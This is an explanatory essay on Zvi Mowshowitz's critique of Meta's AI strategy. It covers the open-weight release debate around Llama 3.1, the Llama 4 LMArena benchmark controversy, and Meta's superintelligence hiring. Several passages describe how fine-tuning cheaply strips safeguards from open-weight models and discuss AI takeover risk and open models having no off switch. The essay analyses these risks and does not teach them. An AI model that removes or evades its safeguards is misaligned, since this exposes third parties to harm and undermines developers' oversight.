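# Zvi Mowshowitz on Meta's AI strategy, from Llama 4 to the superintelligence lab

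## Mowshowitz, Meta and the dispute before Llama 4

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter that follows artificial intelligence (AI) week by week. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, is also a large developer of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mowshowitz has criticised its AI work since at least 2023. Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Meta gave its best models away. The dispute began over that decision and has since widened to include Meta's honesty and competence.

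Mowshowitz studied mathematics, played the card game Magic: The Gathering competitively and worked as a trader before a run of posts about COVID-19 led him to write full-time. In *Bet on it*, from the podcast Complex Systems, he settled on the job description "rogue journalist about AI". He promises newsletter readers about five posts a week. One is a roundup that starts with uses for language models and moves through harms, new products and policy to the risk of catastrophe. Other posts take a single subject. *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, his July 2024 post on a Meta model, goes through the company's 92-page technical document roughly in order. Both kinds of post are long, and much of their text is quoted from social media, interviews and papers, with his verdicts in between. He trims and tidies quotations without marking the changes, and he warns readers that he cannot fully check facts at this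 speed. His posts are therefore good evidence of what he thinks but weaker evidence of what other people said.

He follows AI this closely because he thinks it may kill everyone. In a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said the models of that time seemed almost entirely beneficial, but that the danger begins as AI approaches and passes human ability. He argued that people will give such systems goals, usually to maximize something, such as money. A system with a goal like that can use more resources and power, and humans would lose if they had to compete for them against a more capable rival. Nobody knows how to set a system's goals reliably, he argued, and people may not get a second try after the first failure with a dangerous system. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, competition among many of them could still leave people without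 control of events. He put the chance of disaster at roughly 50 percent, but said the exact figure matters little because few sensible policies would differ between 10 and 90 percent.

His view has not softened much. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in essentially every intellectual task. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz added "probably" before "dies" but otherwise accepted the title's claim. He did not accept that a worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI is the only way to avoid that outcome, but he wanted governments to start building the means to agree on one.

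### What releasing the weights does

A language model is in practice a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The maker of a closed model keeps the list on its own computers and lets people use the model only through its products or programming interface. A model has open weights when anyone can download the list, run it and alter it. Meta says "open source", a term from software, but Mowshowitz prefers "open weights" because Meta keeps much of the surrounding detail private.

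Anyone with a model's weights can work with it without asking the developer. A firm with confidential data can keep it on its own machines. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals, which they can't do through a programming interface. Other companies can serve the model to customers, which mattered in July 2026 when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the planned release of K3's weights would let other organisations host and modify it. Mowshowitz grants these advantages. He was also glad that Meta had published the base model of Llama 3.1, the version before it is trained to behave like an assistant.

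Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. A chatbot refuses to help with a crime because its developer gave it further training, called fine-tuning, to refuse, and more fine-tuning can undo this. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, whom Mowshowitz quoted in the July 2024 post, said that his group's research had shown how to strip the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in minutes for 50 cents. Stephen Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, later counted about 7,000 models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and warned that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

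A developer also cannot take back a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observed that copies spread quickly, and the developer controls none of them. Ladish noted that OpenAI can shut down a customer's malicious version of GPT-4o, while Meta cannot do the same with Llama. Mowshowitz made the same point in *AI #179 Part 2*, a weekly post from the summer of 2026, about a bill in Congress that would require AI companies to be able to switch their models off. He wrote that open models cannot have an off switch.

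### Zuckerberg's case for open release

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, named for its 405 billion parameters and at that point the strongest open-weight model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay alongside it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Its central comparison is between Llama and Linux, the free operating system. Large computer companies once developed their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, and Linux overtook them because anyone could use, adapt and improve it. Zuckerberg expected Llama to overtake closed AI models in the same way.

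Part of the case is commercial. Businesses want models they can adapt to their own data, without depending on a supplier who may change the price or the rules. Meta estimated that the new model cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model. Zuckerberg had his own reason to dislike dependence, because Apple had for years decided what Meta's apps could do on an iPhone. And since Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, it loses little by giving one away. Mowshowitz had explained the strategy in similar terms, though less kindly, a year before on The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*. He argued that if what Meta's rivals sell becomes free, Meta's other strengths count for more.

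On safety, Zuckerberg separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. He argued that open release should reduce unintentional harm because many people can inspect an open system and find its faults. On intentional harm, he asked how much a model adds to what a malicious person can already find with a search engine. He argued that small-scale wrongdoers would face governments and large institutions running equally good models on far more computing power, much as Meta polices its own social networks. He considered hostile states a harder case, but argued that closed laboratories would probably have their models stolen anyway, because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. In his view, secrecy would then mostly deprive universities, small companies and allied countries of the models, and leave a handful of firms in control of a very powerful technology.

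The case is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. In particular, the worry about concentrated power still applies as AI gets stronger, and arguably grows.

### Mowshowitz's reply

The two men barely disagreed about the model itself. Mowshowitz rated Llama 3.1 405B a little behind GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and guessed that people would use it mainly to train other models. He thought there was a more than 99 percent chance that it was safe enough for practical purposes. He expected the release to do more good than harm directly. His one reservation was that it might help China catch up, which he thought could be its largest effect.

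Mowshowitz believed the release was safe because he knew what other models of GPT-4's class could do, not because of Meta's tests. Meta had reported that the model gave "insignificant uplift" to people attempting cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, meaning that it helped them little beyond what they could already do. Mowshowitz answered that testers must work with what an attacker will have, which with open weights is a model without safeguards, and ideally one that the testers have also fine-tuned and connected to other software. Unless Meta had at least given its testers a model without safeguards, he learned little from the result. He also found another result odd. An AI judge scored the 70-billion-parameter model as successful in 24 percent of its attempts at spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim) and the much larger model in only 14 percent.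 He wondered whether the smaller model had judged its own attempts. He feared that a later, unsafe model would pass the same kind of test.

Joshua Saxe of Meta replied to Ladish that the company had published its security tests and a paper describing them. This let outsiders check the work, which is more than many developers offered, but it did not show whether the tests resembled what a determined attacker would do. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest here because it follows from what open weights are and doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence.

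Mowshowitz's reply to the essay is more uneven. He complained that Zuckerberg never mentioned catastrophic risk, even to deny it, which overstates the omission. Zuckerberg briefly mentioned the fear that models might copy themselves or pursue some goal to humanity's detriment. He classed this as unintentional harm, the kind he expected openness to reduce. But he did not explain how public inspection would prevent it, so the complaint is fair on that point.

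Mowshowitz's objection to the comparison with Linux was stronger. People who run a faulty operating system suffer from the fault themselves, so they want it fixed and usually get the chance to fix it. But someone running an AI model may want the behaviour that harms other people, and then it does not help that thousands of others have inspected the code. He also thought that Zuckerberg's two kinds of harm left out cases where nobody means harm or makes an identifiable mistake. If every company hands more decisions to AI because its competitors are doing so, people can lose control of the result.

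Mowshowitz observed that Meta can police its networks because its tools are better than those of the people abusing them, and that giving the abusers the same model removes that advantage. Zuckerberg was counting on defenders having more computing power. Mowshowitz saw no reason why that should be decisive, especially against threats that no one polices the way Meta polices Facebook. Neither man had much evidence for his view in 2024.

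Mowshowitz agreed that the laboratories' security was poor, and concluded that they should improve it. He quoted the researcher Lennart Heim, who noted that a thief keeps a stolen model to itself, while a public release gives the model to everybody, and that files of several hundred gigabytes are easier to guard than ideas. Mowshowitz added that if secrets really were impossible to keep, it would be sensible to prepare to stop anyone from building dangerous models. He also objected that Meta could not both need Llama, to escape dependence on others, and lose little by giving it away because others had models as good. This objection is weaker, because a company can want an alternative to exist and not mind who else uses it.

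Zuckerberg had also predicted that open models would become the standard, while Mowshowitz had predicted that they would not. In July 2026, Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model about to become the strongest open one was at least four months, and more likely six, behind the most capable closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, relayed similar figures for hacking ability from the UK's AI Security Institute: a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Closed models have kept a short lead, but this reassures Mowshowitz less than it might seem to, because any dangerous capability they develop will be free to download in an open model some months later.

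Other people who worry about AI are calmer about the same gap. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights. He doubts that open release can last, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political effort on a ban. He argues that if the leading companies learned to control their systems, a lead of about six months would limit the threat of a takeover by open systems.

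### An objection to the policy, not to every open model

Zuckerberg had framed the choice as between a world with open models and a world without them. Mowshowitz wrote of the second, "That is not my position". He had "zero problem" with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and he would not have been especially concerned about the largest version if he had thought Meta would stop there. The question for him was whether there should be any upper limit on what a company may release.

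Mowshowitz had been harsher in 2023. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called making frontier models and releasing their weights "the worst thing you can do in the world", said that Meta scared him more than China did, and wanted somebody to stop releases like that of Llama 2, a far weaker model. Even then, his argument rested on the precedent rather than on immediate danger. He feared that the public would come to expect every model for free and that the company would find it increasingly hard to hold one back.

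That is why the essay dismayed Mowshowitz more than the model did. Earlier in 2024, around the time of the interview he covered in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg had seemed fairly reasonable to him, willing to open some models and perhaps not others. Now Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was promising to release everything until somebody stopped him. He allowed that this might be sales talk, which Zuckerberg would drop once he had something to hold back. That now looks more likely, because a year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta might have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

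The weakness in Mowshowitz's position is that he has never specified the level of ability at which release becomes unacceptable, and in the 2026 post he conceded that it "has proven higher than I expected". A harmless release is therefore very weak evidence against his view, which makes the view hard to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, proposes one way to set limits, with tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. Mowshowitz has pointed to a way to keep some of the benefit of open release, which is to let vetted researchers study a model's internals while the weights stay private. He also argued in 2026 that freedom is a reason to withhold a truly dangerous model, because once it is on the internet, the only remaining way to control it is to watch everybody who might run it.

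His later writing on Meta centers on three disagreements with the company. The first is whether anyone can trust what Meta claims about its own models, which became a public controversy with the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. The second is whether Zuckerberg's goal of "personal superintelligence", a powerful AI for each person, is worth reaching, and whether the lab he assembled to pursue it can reach it. The third is whether Meta's handling of safety and release is adequate, under a policy that has kept changing. The most recent change came in August 2026, when the company launched a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

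## Llama 4 and whether Meta's claims can be trusted

Meta released two Llama 4 models for download, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, and described a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the network's parameters, the active parameters, process each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), explains that Maverick sends each token through one block of parameters shared by all tokens and one of 128 others, the "experts". This saves computation, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Mowshowitz pointed out that neither Scout nor Maverick would run on a high-end gaming graphics card, which removed one of the attractions of open weights.

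| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Weights released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Weights released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still in training |

Meta claimed that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. It said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests, and roughly matched the new version of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model, on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. It also said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Finally, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, which put it in second place.

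Mowshowitz replied the following week in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, writing that he had never seen a model release so badly received. He moved Meta into the group of AI companies "whose pronouncements about model capabilities are not to be trusted" and which were clearly not among the makers of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek stayed in the better group, and Meta could return if it showed that it deserved to. He also disliked the licence and found the outside safety testing too narrow, but he based his verdict on Meta's honesty and ability. These need separate evidence, because a company can be behind and honest about it. Most of the evidence on honesty concerns LMArena.

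### How LMArena turns votes into scores

A visitor to LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every model a score, chosen so that the scores together fit the recorded votes as well as possible. If one model's score is d points above another's, the chance that it wins a vote between them is

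P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models have equal scores, each is expected to win 50 percent of the votes between them. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64 percent, and one with a 200-point lead 76 percent. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so 1417 has to be compared with other models' scores. The votes also record which answer people liked, which may not be the correct one.

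Mowshowitz called Maverick's LMArena score of 1417 the best evidence in Llama 4's favour if it reflected general ability, which he doubted. LMArena had published a batch of Maverick's answers along with the votes, and he thought the winning answers were "absurdly obnoxious and bad". One of his readers commented that the recipe was to praise the user, write a thousand words in reply to a simple question, and add emojis, needless lists and a wacky persona. Mowshowitz wondered whether people really do prefer flattery and length. If so, that could also explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked low.

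### The Maverick that nobody could download

The model that scored 1417 on LMArena was not the one Meta released. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but did not explain that this version differed from the download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

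LMArena criticized Meta in a statement on 8 April, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. It wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have said plainly that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its rules and promised to test the version that people could download.

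The released version came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reported that it ranked behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much older. The fall of thirty places looks worse than it was, because neighbouring models on the list are often only a few points apart. Even if the released version had scored 150 points less than the experimental one, it would still have won about three in ten votes between the two.

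Presentation accounts for some of the difference. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for features such as length and formatting, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. Fifth is still a good result, so either the experimental version was also better in substance or the adjustment missed some of what pleased voters, such as flattery. Either way, a developer who chose Maverick for its advertised score got a different model, and Mowshowitz was right to hold that against Meta.

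### Picking the best of many variants

One of Mowshowitz's readers described another way to get a high score. A company can enter several versions of a model anonymously, say seven, and publish only the one that scores highest. Even if all seven are equally good, their measured scores will differ because each rests on a limited number of votes, and the luckiest version will score highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of seven scores will be on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the true score, and the highest of 27 about 2 standard deviations above.

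*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested at least 27 private models on LMArena's main ranking shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate ranking for images. Google, the next most active company, had ten. The researchers combined records of about two million LMArena contests with data they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found no private models from academic laboratories, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

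Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models to find out how much luck alone could add. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points. That would raise its chance of winning a vote against an equal from 50 to 53 percent. A 20-point gain is enough to overtake a few close rivals but probably far too small to explain the gap between second place and 32nd.

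Choosing among versions that really differ can add more. The researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. They also simulated the effect but gave inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ, and that they had chosen this number arbitrarily. The objection is correct, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what chance produces. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

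LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, where most of the paper's authors work, to test nine models before release in 2025. The authors acknowledge that Cohere competes on the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of their models was appearing in fewer contests than closed models.

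LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect, but its defence of the practice is less convincing. It argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping a company find its best model, which is true when the company then releases that model. LMArena's first response to the paper stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases publicly. Willison complained that this avoided the question of cherry-picking. The claim was also odd because three weeks earlier, at the Llama 4 launch, the site had ranked a version of Maverick that Meta had not released. LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. This would correct for luck, but it would not stop a company from advertising one model and releasing another.

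None of this shows how much Meta gained from its 27 variants, because Singh and colleagues could not see their scores.

### What Mowshowitz accused Meta of, and what he did not

People accused Meta of several kinds of cheating that week, and Mowshowitz was more careful to separate them than his title suggests.

Mowshowitz thought it clear that Meta had tuned Llama 4 to win votes. In his words, it "fell victim to Goodhart's Law", the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. LMArena's statement and Meta's own description of a chat-optimized version support his view that the model was tuned for votes. He left open whether the target was LMArena itself or a similar ranking inside Meta, and he said other companies were doing the same. He also opened a betting market on whether Meta had cheated on LMArena in some worse way, though he expected nobody would ever know for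 sure.

A second possibility was contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and raise its scores without improving its ability. Meta had trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens. Text collected from the internet on that scale will include published tests, and Mowshowitz argued that a developer has to work hard to keep them out. Contamination can therefore happen without intent if a company doesn't care enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz wrote that one set of results "sure looks like cheating", but repeated that this did not prove intent. After Llama 4, he was less doubtful that Meta would let contamination happen.

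The most serious accusation came from an anonymous post by someone who claimed to be resigning over Llama 4. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reproduced it. The writer alleged that the model had fallen far behind the best open models, and that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training to make the results look acceptable. Mowshowitz quoted the allegation but assumed it was probably false. He did not think Meta would go that far, or that it would have needed to.

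Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". His denial directly answers the anonymous post, but it does not rule out accidental contamination or address the special version for LMArena, which Meta acknowledged.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him from the interview as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His remarks broaden the charge about tuning and selection, since in April 2025 Mowshowitz had evidence only of a special version for LMArena, but they do not support the story about test sets. LeCun had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama,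 according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas, but does not say who admitted it.

This kind of selection is enough reason to distrust Meta's published scores, even if nobody at the company ever trained on a test question, because readers assume that all the results listed under one model's name came from the same model.

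### What the released models could do

Mowshowitz collected every independent result he could find for the versions people could download. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, Maverick scored 4.38 percent and Scout 0.5 percent. Both scored zero on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Maverick did badly at creative writing, and in two other tests it lost to Llama 3.3 70B, an earlier and much smaller Meta model. On a programming test, the Llama 4 models ranked in the bottom half of a long list of only open models.

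The results for long texts were the most damaging, because Meta had heavily promoted Scout's ability to handle 10 million tokens. Meta supported that claim partly with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find a planted detail in a very long document. Mowshowitz objected that finding a detail is much easier than using a long text. The site Fiction.live tests the harder skill with questions about stories in which events unfold and characters know different things. The Decoder reported that at 120,000 tokens, Maverick got 28.1 percent right and Scout 15.6 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones, so Scout was failing at a length well within its training range.

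Some results were better. Maverick scored 54.38 on LiveBench, a general test, just behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mowshowitz called this relatively okay. It finished in the middle of the rankings on another test and narrowly beat Google's small Gemma 3 on a third. One developer he quoted thought it was good at operating other software. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 on an index of seven tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind GPT-4o (50) and DeepSeek's V3 (53). Mowshowitz replied that the firm had confirmed Meta's scores only on tests Meta had chosen.

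Al-Dahle blamed the mixed reports on the companies running the models, which he thought needed several days to set them up properly. Measurement was also part of the problem. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting some correct answers because of how the models phrased them, and Scout's index rose from 36 to 43 once it stopped. But Maverick's changed by only one point, and a mistake in marking multiple-choice answers can't account for the results on Fiction.live.

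Mowshowitz was too harsh about cost. He called Meta's claim of "unrivaled speed and efficiency" almost certainly false, and "unrivaled" was an exaggeration. But Artificial Analysis found that Maverick was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's V3 and up to ten times cheaper than GPT-4o, and that it scored within a few points of both on the index. A cheap, middling model is useful to many businesses. Still, Meta had advertised something better, and the claim was still on its *Llama 4* product page in 2026.

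### The argument from computing budget

One reader who commented on the post thought that Maverick's performance should not have surprised anybody. The usual estimate of the computing work that goes into training is six operations for each active parameter and each token: about two as the text passes through the network and four as the network corrects itself. For Maverick this gives

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

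Training Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, takes about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, 23 times as many as Maverick. The commenter estimated that DeepSeek's V3 used twice as much compute as Maverick, and guessed that GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each used around 3 × 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times Maverick's total. Maverick was also not a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. A strong result with so little compute would have been impressive engineering, and the lack of one was little evidence about Meta's skill.

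Mowshowitz instead concluded that size cannot rescue a company that executes badly, because Meta had tried to copy DeepSeek with vastly greater resources and had come up short. The commenter's figures weaken this argument but do not refute it. Meta had not put those resources into the models it released, but Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's outputs, so its own training budget understates the computing behind it. A later claim by Meta also gives Mowshowitz some support. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the model that Kahn thought put the company back in the race, and claimed to have matched Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing. Some of that saving must come from a year of progress across the field, but probably not all of it.

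The two reached the same conclusion about the frontier for different reasons. The commenter was worried about Behemoth because Meta had trained it on 32,000 chips when people had expected 100,000. By this estimate, Behemoth had used only about a third more computing than Llama 3.1 405B the year before, and perhaps a sixth of what Meta's strongest American rivals were using. Outsiders could not test Meta's claim that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 at science and mathematics, because Meta never released the model. In *Llama 4*, Lockwood attributes that decision to Behemoth's poor performance.

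## Zuckerberg's goals and the lab hired to reach them

In late April 2025, while people were still arguing about Llama 4, Zuckerberg gave two long interviews about what he wanted AI for. One was with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. The other was with Ben Thompson, published in his technology business newsletter, Stratechery, as *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. Mowshowitz disliked the plans Zuckerberg described and would have disliked them even if Llama 4 had been excellent.

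### Ads, feeds and friends

Zuckerberg told Thompson that Meta could make money from AI in four ways, and began with advertising because it was the easiest. A business would name the result it wants and the price it will pay for it, connect a bank account and leave the rest to Meta. Meta's software already measures results and, in his view, finds buyers better than the advertiser can. The remaining step is for AI to make the pictures and videos too.

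Facebook's feed at first showed people posts from their friends, and later added posts from strangers who make content for an audience. Zuckerberg also expects a third layer, made by AI and tailored to each viewer. He described to Patel a video that a viewer could talk to, or jump into like a game. He thinks people will work less as productivity rises and spend more time on entertainment, so he expects the audience to grow.

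Zuckerberg based his case for business messaging on Thailand and Vietnam. As he remembered it, they were about sixth and seventh among Meta's countries by revenue, although their economies rank somewhere in the thirties. Wages there are low enough for shops to pay someone to chat with customers, and AI could do the same job where wages are high. Meta would charge only for the extra sales. The last of the four was Meta AI, the company's assistant, which about a billion people used each month, mostly inside WhatsApp. It might eventually earn money from subscriptions and product recommendations. He said that Meta would be in good shape if two or three of the four succeeded.

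Zuckerberg told Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. He doubted that AI would replace meeting in person, which he considers better when it's possible, but many people can't do it as much as they would like. He told Thompson that everyone should probably have a therapist, and that people without a human one will have an AI. He also wanted an assistant that would make its user a more thoughtful friend. On a small scale, people were already using Meta AI to rehearse hard conversations with a partner or a boss.

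Behind all of this is Zuckerberg's belief that users are usually better than experts at judging what is good for them. "People are smart," he told Patel, and they know what is valuable in their lives. He told Thompson that some years earlier he had made mistakes by deferring to "so-called experts" on what was good for users. When an expert says something is bad and its users say it is good, he now thinks the users are right nine times out of ten. He accepted that products sometimes do harm and that a company should design against it, but he thought that ruling out uses in advance usually deprives people of something they value. This is a respectable position, because a lonely person who gets comfort from a chatbot has some reason to resent a stranger who calls the comfort false.

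### Why choosing something does not make it good

Mowshowitz agreed with more of this than the tone of his reply suggested. He could see the problems Zuckerberg wanted to solve, and he thought Meta was capable of building AI friends, therapists and feeds that help people flourish. But he did not expect Meta's actual products to be anything like that, because "the optimization targets are subtly wrong".

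Companies tune feeds and chatbot companions to increase something they can count, such as how often people come back. Goodhart's law applies to that count as it did to LMArena votes. Mowshowitz mentioned Skinner boxes, the cages in which laboratory animals learn to press a lever for a reward. Once a product has shaped a habit in this way, users come back partly out of habit, so their return is poor evidence that the product is worth coming back to. Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was treating any choice Meta could persuade people to make as good for them, however much Meta had distorted the conditions in which they made it.

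He called this a small version of key parts of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people really want. A designer picks a goal that sounds right, and a powerful process achieves it without satisfying the people the goal was meant to serve. This can happen without malice, though Mowshowitz thought Meta's commercial incentives made it worse. He also worried that if everyone used such products at once, the combined effect on social life could leave people worse off.

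Patel had already put part of this objection to Zuckerberg. He doubted that TikTok users would say they are happy with how much time they spend on it. He had also tried a demonstration of Meta's prototype glasses in which short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision while he sat at a breakfast table. Zuckerberg answered that the demonstration was only meant to show several things running at once, and that people would not like having something compete for their attention all day. His answer addresses the glasses but not the people who keep using a product they wish they used less.

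In the same interview, Zuckerberg accepted a similar objection about benchmarks. He said that tuning too much for rankings like LMArena had "led us astray", and that Meta would instead be guided by what users of its own products report and how they behave. This is better than relying on such rankings, but much of the information still comes from choices people make in settings Meta designs.

Mowshowitz's argument does not show that AI companions hurt people. It also requires someone to decide which influences count as distortion, since every product influences what its users want, and Zuckerberg distrusts the experts who would likely get that job. Neither man can settle the matter with usage figures alone, but a company can ask people months later whether they are glad they used the product, or compare them with similar people who never had it. These methods don't require an expert to decide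 what a good life is.

### Buying a laboratory

Meta spent that summer hiring. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) reported that he would lead a new superintelligence lab with Nat Friedman, the former head of the programming site GitHub. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced that he was putting all of the company's AI work under one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Fortune described as a bet on capital, talent and computing power. His memo named 11 recruits. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* later counted at least 16, including ten from OpenAI, one of whom was Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT.

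Reports differ on how much Meta offered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, disputed this at a company meeting that leaked to the press. According to *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, he implied that only a few candidates for very senior posts might have been offered that much, and said the offer was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". Meta's stock grants typically depended on performance, and some took longer than the usual four years to pay out in full, so anyone who left early could lose part of the money. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put the largest packages at $300 million over four years, though according to the earlier count, none of the recruits from OpenAI had been offered that much. The highest reported figure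 was a billion-dollar package that Zuckerberg offered to one researcher, Andrew Tulloch, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025).

Bosworth's correction was about the form of the pay more than its size. Even by Meta's account, the company was offering a few people more than most companies would pay anyone.

In an interview with The Information, Zuckerberg defended the pay as "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres, on which he planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if all 16 recruits had received $300 million each, the total of $4.8 billion would have been less than 5 percent of a $100 billion building programme. He also denied that people came only for the money. Windows Central quoted him as saying that researchers were asking to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible, and that Meta could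 offer more computing power per researcher than its rivals.

In *AI #123*, his weekly post from early July, Mowshowitz wrote that the recruits from OpenAI "appear to be a big deal". Jiahui Yu had led work on several of OpenAI's recent models, and Hongyu Ren had created o3-mini. Mowshowitz thought the hiring would disrupt OpenAI "even if it's a bad move for Meta". He saw cash as Meta's advantage, while OpenAI could offer shares with more room to rise and the appeal of not being Meta. He also quoted Altman's account, more flattering to OpenAI, that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

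By early August, Mowshowitz was writing about the people who had turned down Meta's offers. One explanation for refusing a fortune is that they expect AI to change the world so much, and so soon, that being in the right place matters more than the money. Mowshowitz counted the refusals as evidence of massive progress to come, but "far from conclusive". Tulloch, for instance, had already spent 11 years at Meta, so he knew what going back would be like and did not need to. A researcher that good might also have better prospects elsewhere even if no upheaval is coming.

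The economist Tyler Cowen, who is sceptical about superintelligence, thought a billion dollars for an exceptional researcher was a bargain. Meta was worth about $2 trillion, so such a hire would pay for itself by raising the company's value by 0.05 percent. Mowshowitz did not dispute the price, but he objected to Cowen's claim that investors had bid Meta up mainly because of AI. He thought they were paying for the profits of its social networks, and that anyone who wanted to bet on AI would do better to buy shares in stronger AI companies, starting with Google. He is probably right about the shares, but the hire would still be a bargain, because AI that sells slightly more advertising is worth a great deal to a company that depends on it. We can therefore infer little from the salaries about whether Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, since they could make sense either way.

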